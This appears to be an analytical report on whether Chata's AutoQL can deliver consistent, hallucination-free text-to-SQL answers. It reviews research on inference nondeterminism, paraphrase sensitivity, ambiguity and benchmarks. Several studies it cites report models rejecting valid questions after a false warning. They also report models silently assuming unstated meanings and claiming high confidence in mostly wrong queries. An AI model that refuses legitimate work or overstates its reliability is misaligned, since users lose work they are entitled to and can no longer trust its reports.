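A company that runs its own open-weight model can now switch on deterministic output. SGLang added such a mode within weeks of the Thinking Machines post and built on its methods, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The other leading serving program, vLLM, also has one, though its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature beta. The page lists dozens of models the developers have tested with it, and its examples use a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed.

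These modes do not always produce identical scores. Qin and colleagues tested whether each program's scores stayed the same when they varied the batch, the way the program divided up the prompt and its reuse of earlier work. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every category of test. The test is strict, because a slightly different score seldom changes the token. The researchers' own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved mathematically that its design is deterministic, given certain assumptions about the underlying software.

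The modes also still slow text generation. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second on a range of workloads. In one test, a single request that needed deterministic output slowed ten others that didn't, and cut the server's total output by more than half. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then recalculates it in fixed-size blocks and goes back to correct any token that doesn't match. Only requests that need determinism go through this check, so a bank could use it for regulatory figures and leave it off for drafting emails.

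Customers of commercial services have fewer options because several providers no longer let them set the temperature. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any custom temperature, and Google tells developers to delete the setting in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Anthropic still accepts the setting on some models, but *GYROval* (2026) quotes its documentation as warning that even at zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

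The most detailed test of current services is in Suzuki's *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026). He gave each model whole public documents about blood glucose meters and asked whether they met a particular requirement, with a verdict, a reason and supporting quotations. He tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two services, and sent each of 70 prompts five times a day for two days. For comparison, he ran Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B on his own server in vLLM's deterministic mode.

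The table shows some of the results from the first day. Each number is how many of the 70 prompts gave different results across the five runs.

| Model and service | Verdict differed | Any text differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft Azure | 18 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | 0 | 2 |
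| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's Gemini API | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, own server | 0 | 0 |

None of the 14 commercial combinations was fully repeatable, and 12 changed at least one verdict over the two days. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a temperature of zero and applied it, and its results still depended on which company ran it. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts throughout the first day but changed one or two on the second, so a one-day test would have missed the problem. Gemma returned identical text in all 700 runs.

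Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic document checker, and he tested that product's model against the commercial ones. He has an interest in the result, but the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat. His task also required judging long documents, which probably allows more variation than writing a short SQL query.

Two of his other experiments help in judging Chata's claim. When he sent Gemma eight streams of requests at once with the deterministic mode off, its text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and its verdict on five. With the mode on, the same model's text and verdicts did not vary, but the run took 18% longer. He also moved his full document-checking system to a different type of GPU without changing the software, and 34 of 776 verdicts changed. A second machine with that type of GPU reproduced the new results exactly.

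### Output drift in financial tasks

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), IBM researchers Khatchadourian and Franco tested repeatability on work closer to Chata's. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three large banks, writing a short client summary in a fixed format, and turning plain-language questions into SQL for a small invented database. They ran each task 16 times per model at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. They counted two outputs as the same only if every character matched.

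At a temperature of zero, these shares of the outputs were identical:

| Model | Parameters | Bank reports | SQL | Client summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | not given | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Consistency depended heavily on the task. Four of the five models wrote the same SQL every time, even at a temperature of 0.2, which made all four less consistent on the bank reports. SQL queries are short and follow strict grammar, so the model probably assigns most tokens a probability near 1, and mild sampling or rounding errors would rarely change them. This result matters for Chata's claim because it suggests that ordinary LLMs can be consistent at the job AutoQL does. The evidence is thin, though,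 because the test used a toy database and 16 identical runs are compatible with a true consistency as low as about 81%.

Khatchadourian and Franco emphasize model size more. They concluded that inconsistency is inherent in very large models and that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Their data don't support such a general conclusion, because only one model they tested had more than 100 billion parameters, and IBM's cloud service ran it on equipment the researchers didn't control.

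Evidence from before and after the IBM study points to the serving software instead. Thinking Machines Lab had already made a model with 235 billion parameters produce identical output on repeated runs. vLLM now lists GPT-OSS-120B, the worst performer in the IBM study, among the models its developers have verified in deterministic mode. The kind of model may still matter on ordinary servers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, reports that rounding differences were especially disruptive in reasoning models, a category that includes GPT-OSS. In these models, a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

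No one appears to have independently repeated the SQL test. Khatchadourian has published two follow-ups on AI agents, which look up information with software tools before deciding what to do. *Replayable Financial Agents* tested models on invented compliance alerts and data errors. Qwen2.5 7B made the same decision in all eight runs on each of the 50 compliance cases, but on only 94% of the data errors. The commercial Gemini and Claude models made the same decision in every run on 64–94% of cases, depending on the model and task, but they had only three runs per case, which made consistency easier. Khatchadourian notes that a system that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will give the same answer throughout 73% of three-run tests but only 43% of eight-run tests.

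In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each case. About 95% of runs gave the most common decision for that case, but only about half followed the most common path, meaning the same lookups with the same inputs and results. In one case, Claude made the same decision three times but searched for past errors with different words, and one of the searches found nothing. An auditor who checked only the decisions would have missed this. Two models that ran on local computers repeated both the decision and the path exactly, but on a simpler task with four fixed steps.

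The follow-ups share an author and some data with the original study, so they extend it but don't independently confirm it. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a March 2026 preprint by Rover and colleagues, provides separate evidence from 4,104 experiments run at a temperature of zero with fixed seeds. Models behind commercial services reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local computers. The differing answers usually meant nearly the same thing. Such differences may be acceptable in a summary, but changing a single word in a SQL query can change the total it returns.

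### Deterministic and generative are not opposites

Press coverage of the funding round presented deterministic AI as the alternative to generative AI. BetaKit wrote that a deterministic model learns to follow "rigid logic", while "probabilistic (or generative)" models predict the most likely answer, so their answers can vary. This explanation treats three separate properties as one: whether a program computes probabilities, whether it writes new text, and whether it always gives the same output for the same input. The examples below combine these properties in different ways.

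| Program | Computes probabilities | Writes new text | Repeats exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database running a saved query on unchanged data | no | no | yes |
| Parallel sum in whatever order the cores finish | no | no | no |
| Qwen3-235B, standard software | yes | yes | no |
| Qwen3-235B, batch-invariant software | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows describe the same model, which computed probabilities and generated an essay about Feynman in both cases. The fix changed only the order in which it added numbers. Predicting the most likely answer doesn't cause variation either, because a program that always picks the most likely token follows a fixed rule. Its output changes only if something changes the probabilities.

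AutoQL probably belongs in the last row. It writes a new query for each question, which is a form of generation, and its refusals suggest that it scores its own output. This doesn't contradict Chata's claim of consistency, but the word "deterministic" doesn't imply that AutoQL works on a different principle from an LLM, or that no LLM could match its consistency.

Chata can fairly reply that a small model serving one database is much easier to keep deterministic than a shared cloud service. A customer that hosts AutoQL itself can keep the software, hardware and model version unchanged, and can delay updates until it has tested them. Users of a commercial LLM can do little of this, because providers retire old models on a few months' notice and can change their equipment without telling anyone. Even an open-weight model's output can vary if someone else runs it. Higton, Tucker and Barrie found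 in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that a temperature of zero did not guarantee consistent output when a routing service sent their requests to different hosts.

The narrow task also makes repeated runs more likely to match. SQL queries are short, so there are fewer tokens at which two runs could diverge. A model trained on many examples from a single database may also give nearly all the probability to one token at each step, which would make close ties rare. A small model can be fast enough to handle requests one at a time, so that other users' questions cannot affect the order in which it adds numbers.

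These advantages make Chata's claim plausible but don't prove it. Chata also offers AutoQL as a shared cloud service, and customers who use that version depend on how Chata runs it. Running on ordinary processors (CPUs) doesn't solve the problem by itself, because changes in batch size affect CPU servers too, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. Chata hasn't published how it keeps the order of calculations constant, or any test of repeatability under load.

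Any vendor could imitate consistency by saving the query its system wrote the first time someone asked a question and reusing that query whenever the question was repeated word for word. An LLM product that did this would look perfectly consistent in a demonstration. Users would notice the difference only when they reworded the question, which is a separate test from determinism.

A customer can check the basic claim with little effort during a pilot. It should freeze a copy of the data, note the model version, and ask the same questions many times over several days, at both busy and quiet hours. It should compare the SQL as well as the figures, since two different queries can return the same total. Suzuki calculates that five identical runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of variation above 45% per run. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a chance above 1% takes about 300 identical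 runs, which a script could complete in an afternoon and then repeat on other days.

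## Why a consistent answer can still be wrong

A system can pass a repeatability test by giving the same wrong answer 300 times. In its press release, *Chata Technologies Inc closes 10M USD Series A* (2026), Chata promises "100% consistent" responses and says it solves the hallucination problem holding back AI in regulated finance. A buyer could take "100% consistent" to mean any of four properties, each of which needs its own test.

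| Property | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same words get the same answer if the data, date and model version stay the same | Ask one question 300 times on a frozen copy of the data |
| Paraphrase stability | Different wordings of the same question get the same answer | Write 50 questions in five wordings each, have two analysts confirm that the wordings match in meaning, and count the sets with five identical answers |
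| Correctness | The answer is what the user asked for | Have analysts work out 300 answers without seeing the software's, then compare |
| Coverage | The user gets an answer at all | Put 300 real users' questions to the system and count those that return data |

A program that answered "0" to everything would score 100% for determinism, paraphrase stability and coverage, but would almost always be wrong. Refusing every question would prevent wrong figures but make the program useless. Sample size also matters in the correctness test because, as with repeated runs, 300 matching answers rule out an error rate above 1%, while 100 rule out only a rate above 3%.

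### One question with eight answers

Suppose that on April 15, 2026, a finance manager at an invented firm types "What was our revenue from Acme last quarter?" "Revenue" may mean gross revenue, which is everything the firm invoiced, or net revenue, which leaves out refunds. The firm's fiscal year starts on February 1, so "last quarter" may mean the calendar quarter from January to March or the fiscal quarter from November to January. "Acme" may mean Acme Group with all its subsidiaries, or just one subsidiary, Acme Retail. Together, these choices give eight possible readings, each with its own figure:

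| Customer | Jan–Mar, gross | Jan–Mar, net | Nov–Jan, gross | Nov–Jan, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme Group | $180,000 | $160,000 | $155,000 | $145,000 |
| Acme Retail | $45,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 | $30,000 |

The manager is preparing a board report, which uses net revenue, fiscal quarters and whole corporate groups, so the correct figure is $145,000. The software adds up Acme Group's gross invoices for January to March and returns $180,000, which is 24% too high. The query runs without an error, and every invoice in the total is real.

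If she doubts the figure and asks again, she gets $180,000 again. Repeating a measurement helps only when the errors vary. Suppose the software interprets 90% of such questions correctly. It repeats its right and wrong answers equally reliably, so ten identical answers leave the probability where it started:

```
P(right | ten identical answers) = (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9
```

A chatbot that returned $180,000 six times and $145,000 four times would at least have shown her that something was wrong. But Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, found that consistency is a weak guide to correctness. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini write eight queries for each of 800 difficult questions and tested whether agreement among the eight predicted a correct answer. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.675. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right query gets a higher score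 than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement was least predictive on the simpler questions, where all eight queries often gave the same wrong answer.

A deterministic system can get this weak signal without varying its answers. The probability the model assigned to its own query scored 0.669 in the same test, and AutoQL could calculate something similar. Asking the model to review its work helped less. When GPT-4o-mini checked and revised its queries, the share that were correct rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet it reported at least 90% confidence in nearly all its queries.

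The manager could find her error by comparing the figure with the firm's accounts or by checking how AutoQL interpreted her question. According to Chata's user guide, *Analyzing & Exploring Data* (2025), the "Interpreted As" line shows each filter with the matching database column in brackets. She might see there that "Acme" meant the whole group, but she would notice the missing refunds only if the line distinguished gross from net revenue. She could also click on the total to "drill down" to the underlying records, where invoices dated February and March would show that AutoQL had used the wrong quarter.

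Both checks, like AutoQL's button for reporting wrong answers, depend on her having a reason to look. Users mostly report figures that look wrong, so retraining on their reports probably fixes obvious errors before believable ones.

Chata can prevent many of these errors by asking the customer during setup what "revenue" means. This works less well if departments use the same word to mean different things. In its *FAQs*, Chata gives the example of "invoice", which may mean one thing to accountants and another to warehouse staff. Chata says a machine learning model works out the meaning from the question's context, but the manager's short question provides very little context.

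Even a correctness test can miss an error. In a quarter without refunds, gross and net revenue are equal, so a query that uses the wrong one still returns the right figure. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes this problem in text-to-SQL research. Checking queries against the single database supplied with a standard test made two models look more reliable than two SQL experts judged them to be. A buyer should therefore repeat the test on a second copy of the data with some rows changed and a few refunds added.

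### What Chata's success rate measures

Chata's *FAQs* give an "expected query success rate" of 87–95% and define success as returning data. The rate therefore measures coverage, and the manager's $180,000 would count as a success. In Richardson's test, whether a query ran and returned rows predicted its correctness no better than guessing (AUROC 0.500).

Chata has not published an error rate for the questions AutoQL answers, so the table uses hypothetical rates of 2% and 10% among the answers. It shows the results for 1,000 questions at each end of Chata's range.

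| Answered | Refused | Hypothetical error rate | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 870 | 130 | 2% | 853 | 17 |
| 870 | 130 | 10% | 783 | 87 |
| 950 | 50 | 2% | 931 | 19 |
| 950 | 50 | 10% | 855 | 95 |

A system with 19 wrong answers and one with 95 could both advertise a 95% success rate.

The table keeps the error rate constant as coverage rises, which is optimistic. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) describes the usual way for a system to decide when to refuse. The system gives each query a confidence score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage by letting through queries with lower scores. Suppose that 3% of the 870 answers with the highest scores are wrong, but 30% of the next 80 are. Raising coverage from 87% to 95% then adds 56 right answers and 24 wrong ones, which almost doubles the number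 of errors, from 26 to 50.

The best threshold for refusing to answer depends on how much a refusal and a mistake each cost. If a refusal costs $20 of an analyst's time and an unnoticed wrong figure costs $500 on average, the system should answer only when the chance of such an error is below 20/500, or 4%. A bank preparing a regulatory return would want a stricter threshold than a retailer checking its stock, so buyers should ask Chata whether they can set their own.

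Richardson measured the trade-off on the same difficult questions. GPT-4o-mini got 45% of them right. The best confidence score combined several signals, including whether two other LLMs judged each query correct. At a loose threshold, the system answered 58% of questions and got 38% of those wrong. At a strict threshold, it answered 9% and got 14% of those wrong. A stronger model would do much better, so these percentages don't indicate how accurate AutoQL is.

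Another of Richardson's findings supports Chata's decision to build a separate model for each customer. Small models trained to recognize wrong queries scored 0.77–0.80 on databases they had seen in training but only about 0.66 on new ones, so a confidence check built for one customer's database could work fairly well on that database. The check would need queries labeled right or wrong to train on, though, and Richardson used 6,400 of them. Chata hasn't explained how AutoQL calculates its confidence or whether it trains on such examples.

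### The claim that AutoQL cannot hallucinate

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov titled their note *Deterministic AI That Does Not Lie*. They write that AutoQL has "no mechanism by which it fabricates a plausible-sounding figure". A hallucination is plausible output that has no basis in the data or sources, and the case for their claim has four steps:

1. A hallucinated figure has no basis in the data.
2. AutoQL writes a query and leaves the figures to the database.
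3. A database returns only values that it stores or calculates from stored values.
4. Every figure from AutoQL therefore has a basis in the data, so AutoQL doesn't hallucinate.

This argument identifies a real advantage over a chatbot that writes a revenue figure without consulting any records. The objection to it begins with what the user wanted:

1. The manager wants the answer to her question, and other figures from the database are no use to her.
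2. A model writes the query and can choose the wrong column, filter or join.
3. The database runs a wrong query just as readily as a right one.
4. AutoQL can therefore return a plausible figure that doesn't answer her question.

Both arguments can be correct because they address different risks. AutoQL's design largely prevents it from making up numbers that should come from the database, but it can still select the wrong ones. A wrong figure of $180,000 does the board the same harm whether a chatbot made it up or a database added up the wrong invoices. But only the database's figure comes with a query someone can inspect to find the mistake, which is a good reason to prefer it.

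Some wrong queries produce numbers that are almost invented. Suppose a firm has sent Acme two invoices, for $100,000 and $80,000, and also keeps a table of contacts that lists three people at Acme. A query that needlessly joins the invoice and contact tables matches each invoice with all three contacts, so it counts every invoice three times and returns $540,000 instead of $180,000. The database calculated that total from real rows, but the firm never billed it.

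The claim that figures come only from stored values also has an exception, since a SQL query can itself contain numbers. If someone asks for revenue in euros and the database has no exchange rates, a model could write a made-up rate into the query. The database would still run that query, though AutoQL's training may well prevent the model from writing it.

The protection against invented figures comes from having the database do the arithmetic, so an LLM that writes SQL has it too, whether or not the LLM is deterministic. That protection ends once AutoQL returns the result. Chata suggests in its press release that LLM-based agents can call AutoQL and so base their work on reliable figures. But an agent words each question and writes up the result, so its reports could vary even if AutoQL were perfectly deterministic. The agent might ask for "Acme revenue" on Monday and "Acme sales" on Tuesday,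 or copy $145,000 into a report as $154,000.

### Errors in a chain of questions

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov also argue that small error rates add up when an analysis has several steps. If an LLM-based tool is right 95% of the time, a three-step analysis is right 85.7% of the time and a ten-step analysis only 59.9%:

```
0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857
0.95^10            = 0.599
```

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a deterministic system. If AutoQL interprets 95% of questions correctly, a chain of ten different questions has the same 59.9% chance of being entirely right. To show that AutoQL does better, Chata would need evidence that the system is right more often at each step.

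The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. Real errors often share a cause. If all ten questions involve revenue and the model misunderstands "revenue", all ten answers are wrong. The whole chain could be right anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two errors ever fall in the same chain, to 95% of the time, if the steps always succeed or fail together.

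By the same multiplication, if Chata's AutoQL returns data for 87–95% of questions, all ten questions in a chain would return data only 25–60% of the time. That forecast would be unfair, because users can see when AutoQL refuses a question, and someone building a regular report would keep only the questions that work. But someone building a report with an LLM can also test each step, and the analysts' calculation doesn't allow for that.

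Determinism changes how errors are spread over time. Suppose a bank produces a ten-query report every month, with a 59.9% chance that the whole report is correct. If an LLM writes new queries each month and its errors are independent from month to month, about seven of the year's 12 reports will be correct, and the bank won't know which. A deterministic system will usually get all 12 right or all 12 wrong, as long as the model doesn't change and new data doesn't affect how it interprets the questions. The average number of correct reports is the same, but one careful check in January can cover the whole year.

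This is a strong argument for determinism in routine reporting, provided someone does the January check. A bank that uses an LLM can get much the same benefit by having an analyst approve the ten queries, then saving and rerunning them. AutoQL's advantage would be greater for new questions that nobody has had time to check, but determinism doesn't ensure that those answers are right.

### Reworded questions

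A guarantee that identical questions get the same answer doesn't apply when a colleague words the question differently. Recent research has tested LLMs for this problem, but has not tested AutoQL.

Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, took 1,000 questions from Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL test with fairly simple databases. They gave an LLM the correct SQL for each question and had it write ten new questions with the same meaning. All four models they tested did worse on the new wordings:

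| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

These drops probably overstate the problem, because some rewordings changed the question. One original question asked for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. The reworded version asked only for "the distribution of countries across different continents", which doesn't indicate that the answer should include IDs. The effect was also smaller on BIRD, a harder test with more realistic databases. On FIBEN, a set of 300 questions about a financial database with 41 tables, any difference was within the margin of error. These results suggest that sensitivity to wording depends heavily on the database, and FIBEN is the closest of the three to Chata's market.

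*SPENCE* (2026) shows how rewording a question can change the calculation. In one example, an LLM received several versions of a question about the average number of schools that opened each month in Alameda County in 1980. Depending on the version, it counted school names, counted ID codes or averaged the opening dates themselves. Two of its queries differed only in dividing the count by 12 or by 12.0. Many databases drop the remainder when they divide one whole number by another, so 20 schools would give 1 a month with the first query and 1.67 with the second.

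However, changes in SQL don't always matter. In *SQLStructEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 Spider questions, checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same, and had seven LLMs write ten queries for each version. For 19.5% of questions with Gemini 3 Pro and 90% with GPT-5 mini, at least one rewording changed the query structure that the model used most often. Many of these alternatives return the same answer, such as counting all rows or counting all ID numbers. Others return the same answer only until the data changes. For example, one query for the cheapest product might return a single row while another returns every product tied for the lowest price, and no one would notice the difference until there was a tie.

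Zhou and colleagues also tested a design that resembles the "rigid logic" in press descriptions of Chata. GPT-5 mini filled in a structured form with the tables, joins, filters and groupings for each query, and a deterministic program turned the form into SQL. The share of correct queries rose from 74.2% to 78.5%, but more than a fifth were still wrong. The program assembled the queries reliably, but the forms sometimes left out a necessary join or condition.

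Chata can reduce the problem by including many wordings of each question in its training data. It also suggests complete questions as the user types, which steers people toward wordings the model was trained on. An agent that calls AutoQL directly may not receive those suggestions, so buyers who plan to use agents should include agent-written questions in the paraphrase test.

### Ambiguous questions

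A paraphrase test assumes that each question has one right answer. According to *ARCS* (2026), the main text-to-SQL tests make the same assumption, which is rarely true in practice, especially when users don't know the subject well. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how a system would handle the Acme question.

Researchers have built newer tests from ambiguous questions, and *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) uses two of them. In AMBROSIA, the ambiguity comes from the language, as when a phrase could apply to more than one part of a sentence. In AmbiQT, it comes from the database, which might have two columns with similar names or store a total alongside the items that make it up. According to *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), AMBROSIA's official test set has 1,000 ambiguous questions with 2,000 interpretations. The Acme question is ambiguous in both ways, since "last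 quarter" is vague in ordinary English and "revenue" could match either a gross or a net column.

The largest recent experiment on whether models notice problems in questions is *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). It paired each of 1,800 ordinary questions with a flawed version. An LLM did most of the rewriting, and people reviewed the results. Some flawed questions were ambiguous, some contradicted themselves, and others asked for information that the database didn't contain. The experiment tested 16 LLMs on both versions at a temperature of zero, with three sets of instructions. The table gives the averages across the models.

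| What the instructions told the model | Noticed the flaw | Wrote SQL for the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flaws | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain an error | 67% | 90% |
| The question contains an error | 93% | 52% |

Stronger warnings made the models detect more flaws but also reject many good questions. The warning in the last row was false for the original questions, but many models acted on it anyway. The largest Qwen3.5 model wrote SQL for fewer than 1% of those questions. Without a warning, the newest GPT and Claude models detected more flaws than their predecessors, but a newer DeepSeek model detected fewer than an older one (25% compared with 42%). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49%.

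Ambiguity was among the hardest flaws for the models to detect. When the instructions mentioned a possible error, the models spotted 97% of self-contradictory questions but only 24% of ambiguous ones. In 73% of the 8,000 failures that Lin and colleagues examined, the model had filled the gap with an unsupported assumption. One question asked about the "person with id 5" in a database that had no table of people, and a model could assume, without saying so, that "person" meant "actor". In the Acme error, the software likewise picks one meaning without telling the user that there were others.

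These flaws are artificial, and real users may make different mistakes. AutoQL might do better than a general-purpose LLM, because Chata can teach it which terms are ambiguous in a particular customer's database. But the results show that a model can write SQL well without being able to detect a bad question.

### Systems that ask or decline

AutoQL's safeguard for such questions is the helper model that suggests clearer wording. If it works on the Acme question, the manager would see an option such as "net revenue from Acme Group last fiscal quarter" before any figure. Chata hasn't published how many ambiguous questions the model catches or how often it flags a clear one by mistake.

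Researchers have tried several designs with the same aim. *AmbiSQL* (2025) presents a system that finds ambiguous phrases, sorts them by type and asks the user multiple-choice questions about them. Too many questions would annoy users, so another design, in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025), asks the one that should reduce uncertainty most. Uncertainty between two meanings with probabilities p and 1 − p is measured in bits:

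```
H = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)
```

If the manager is equally likely to mean the calendar quarter or the fiscal quarter, asking her which one resolves one bit of uncertainty. If the firm uses "revenue" to mean revenue after refunds 90% of the time, asking about refunds resolves only 0.47 bits on average, so the system should ask about the quarter first. It might never ask about refunds, and would then be wrong about them 10% of the time.

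Other systems stop when an answer is uncertain. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) describes one that detects an uncertain choice of table while the model is working, then halts and either tries to correct the error or asks a person. *LatentRefusal* (2026) describes a filter that examines signals inside the model and can refuse a question before the model writes any SQL. Errors in querying medical records pose a risk similar to errors in querying financial ones, and *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) presents a system for hospital databases that can refuse a question, abandon an unpromising attempt or withhold a finished answer. Research on hospital databases has also used a scoring method that penalizes wrong answers, so a system can't raise its score just by guessing.

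A buyer can test AutoQL's safeguard during the pilot. According to *AutoQL Pilot Process*, an outline hosted by Microsoft, Chata and the customer agree on success criteria before the pilot begins, and Chata retrains the model during the second and third months. Under the outline, the pilot should show that users had successful experiences with the model. This is a weak standard for correctness, because a manager who receives an answer of $180,000 in seconds may be satisfied even if the figure is wrong. The customer should add minimum scores for all four properties to the criteria and run the final tests after the last retraining.

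To test AutoQL on ambiguous questions, the customer can use a method from *Beyond Correctness* (2026), whose experiments include only tasks that a system can solve once it has all the missing information. The tester would first ask for "net revenue from Acme Group, including subsidiaries, from November 1, 2025, to January 31, 2026". If AutoQL returns the correct figure, $145,000, it can write the right query, and the tester can then ask the ambiguous version, "What was our revenue from Acme last quarter?" AutoQL passes if it responds with a clarifying question or offers clearer versions to choose from. If it returns $180,000 without doing either, it has missed the ambiguity.

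## How systems built on large language models answer the same questions

A general-purpose LLM has not been trained on a particular company's database, so it usually works as an agent, using software tools to look up the details each time someone asks a question. *HarnessSQL* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version with four tools, which list the tables, show a table's columns with some sample values, run a trial query and submit the final query.

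Suppose a manager at the invented wealth management firm types "total fees by region last month" on April 15. An agent with these tools might take six steps:

| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the tables | clients, trades |
| 2 | Show the columns of "trades" | trade_id, client_id, trade_date, fee |
| 3 | Run a query that groups trades by region | Error: no column called "region" |
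| 4 | Show the columns of "clients" | client_id, name, region |
| 5 | Run a query that joins the two tables | East 225, West 80 |
| 6 | Submit the query from step 5 | |

The database added up the fees, as it does for AutoQL, so these figures are equally protected against invention. The two systems differ in how they write the query. AutoQL's model learned the link between the tables in training, weeks before the question. The agent found it by trial and error in a few seconds, and it could use a column that someone added to the database that morning. But the agent needed several LLM calls, and sampling or server load can make two runs diverge at any of them.

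A system can also use trial queries to learn how the data is stored. Microsoft's *SQL query generation from natural language* (2026) lists obscure column names and important data buried inside other fields among the reasons a system has to explore a database before writing the final query. Snowflake, a large cloud database company, gives the example of a user who types "USA" when the database stores "United States of America". A query for "USA" would return nothing, prompting the agent to look at the stored values. AutoQL's helper model for names does a similar job.

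Error messages reveal only the queries that fail, so they would not catch one that left out the dates.

Small models need training to use such tools well. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on records of successful sessions and then on its own attempts. Its score on 135 difficult tasks rose from 15.5% to 45.2%. OmniSQL's largest model, which has four times as many parameters but writes each query in one go, scored 14.8%. Some of the gain probably came from familiarity with the databases, because those used in training and testing came from the same collection. The trained model scored 24.8% on another benchmark with different databases. Chata also relies on familiarity with the database, and these results suggest that this familiarity helps.

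### What the public tests contain

A text-to-SQL benchmark consists of databases, questions and an answer key of "gold" queries written by people. To score a system, a program runs the system's query and the gold query on the same database and counts the answer as correct if both return the same rows. Execution accuracy is the share of answers counted as correct.

The most widely used benchmark is BIRD. According to its paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, BIRD has 12,751 questions about 95 databases from fields including healthcare and hockey. The databases keep the messy values of real data. Many questions come with an expert's hint, such as that only an account's owner can take out a loan. Real users don't supply such hints, though a well-prepared business system might store them. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

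The Spider 2.0 benchmark is closer to the work of a large company's analysts. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (Lei et al., 2025) describes 632 tasks on databases that often have more than 1,000 columns, and some answers take over 100 lines of SQL. A version called Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 tasks, all on Snowflake's system. In the paper's tests, an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of the Spider 2.0 tasks, compared with 73.0% on BIRD and 91.2% on the original Spider. Activant Capital mistakenly presents Spider 2.0 as an easy academic test and BIRD as the realistic one.

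Newer benchmarks use companies' private data or rules. BEAVER takes its questions from real corporate data warehouses, large databases that combine records from many systems. *EntSQL* (2026) includes finance and treasury questions that depend on a company's own reporting rules. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) tested seven leading methods on two financial datasets in commercial use.

### Scores in 2026

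The best BIRD score rose from just under 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026, according to Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL*. Google's Gemini-SQL2 had taken first place in June with 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The table lists the August score with recent results on other tests. The BEAVER result comes from *NIFT-SQL* (2026), and the last row comes from *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026).

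| Test | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD | Leaderboard's best, August 2026 | 82% |
| Part of BIRD with a corrected answer key | ReViSQL-K2.6, 16 attempts per question | 93.0% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Native mini, May 2026 | 90.3% |
| BEAVER | Agents using GPT-5.2 | 10.8% |
| Two commercial financial datasets | Best of seven methods | 50% at most |
| 227 questions on recently published databases | Agent using Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.6–97.4% |

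Much of this enormous range reflects differences between the databases. The questions in the financial datasets were simple to ask, such as a company's quarterly revenue, but the databases stored measures, currencies and types of period as numeric codes, with the meanings in dozens of separate reference tables. A query might need code 2 for quarterly figures and code 3 for annual ones, and it would run with either. Over 99% of the queries in the test ran, yet at least half the answers were wrong, often because a filter used the wrong code. This is the most relevant result in the table for a company like Chata that sells to financial firms.

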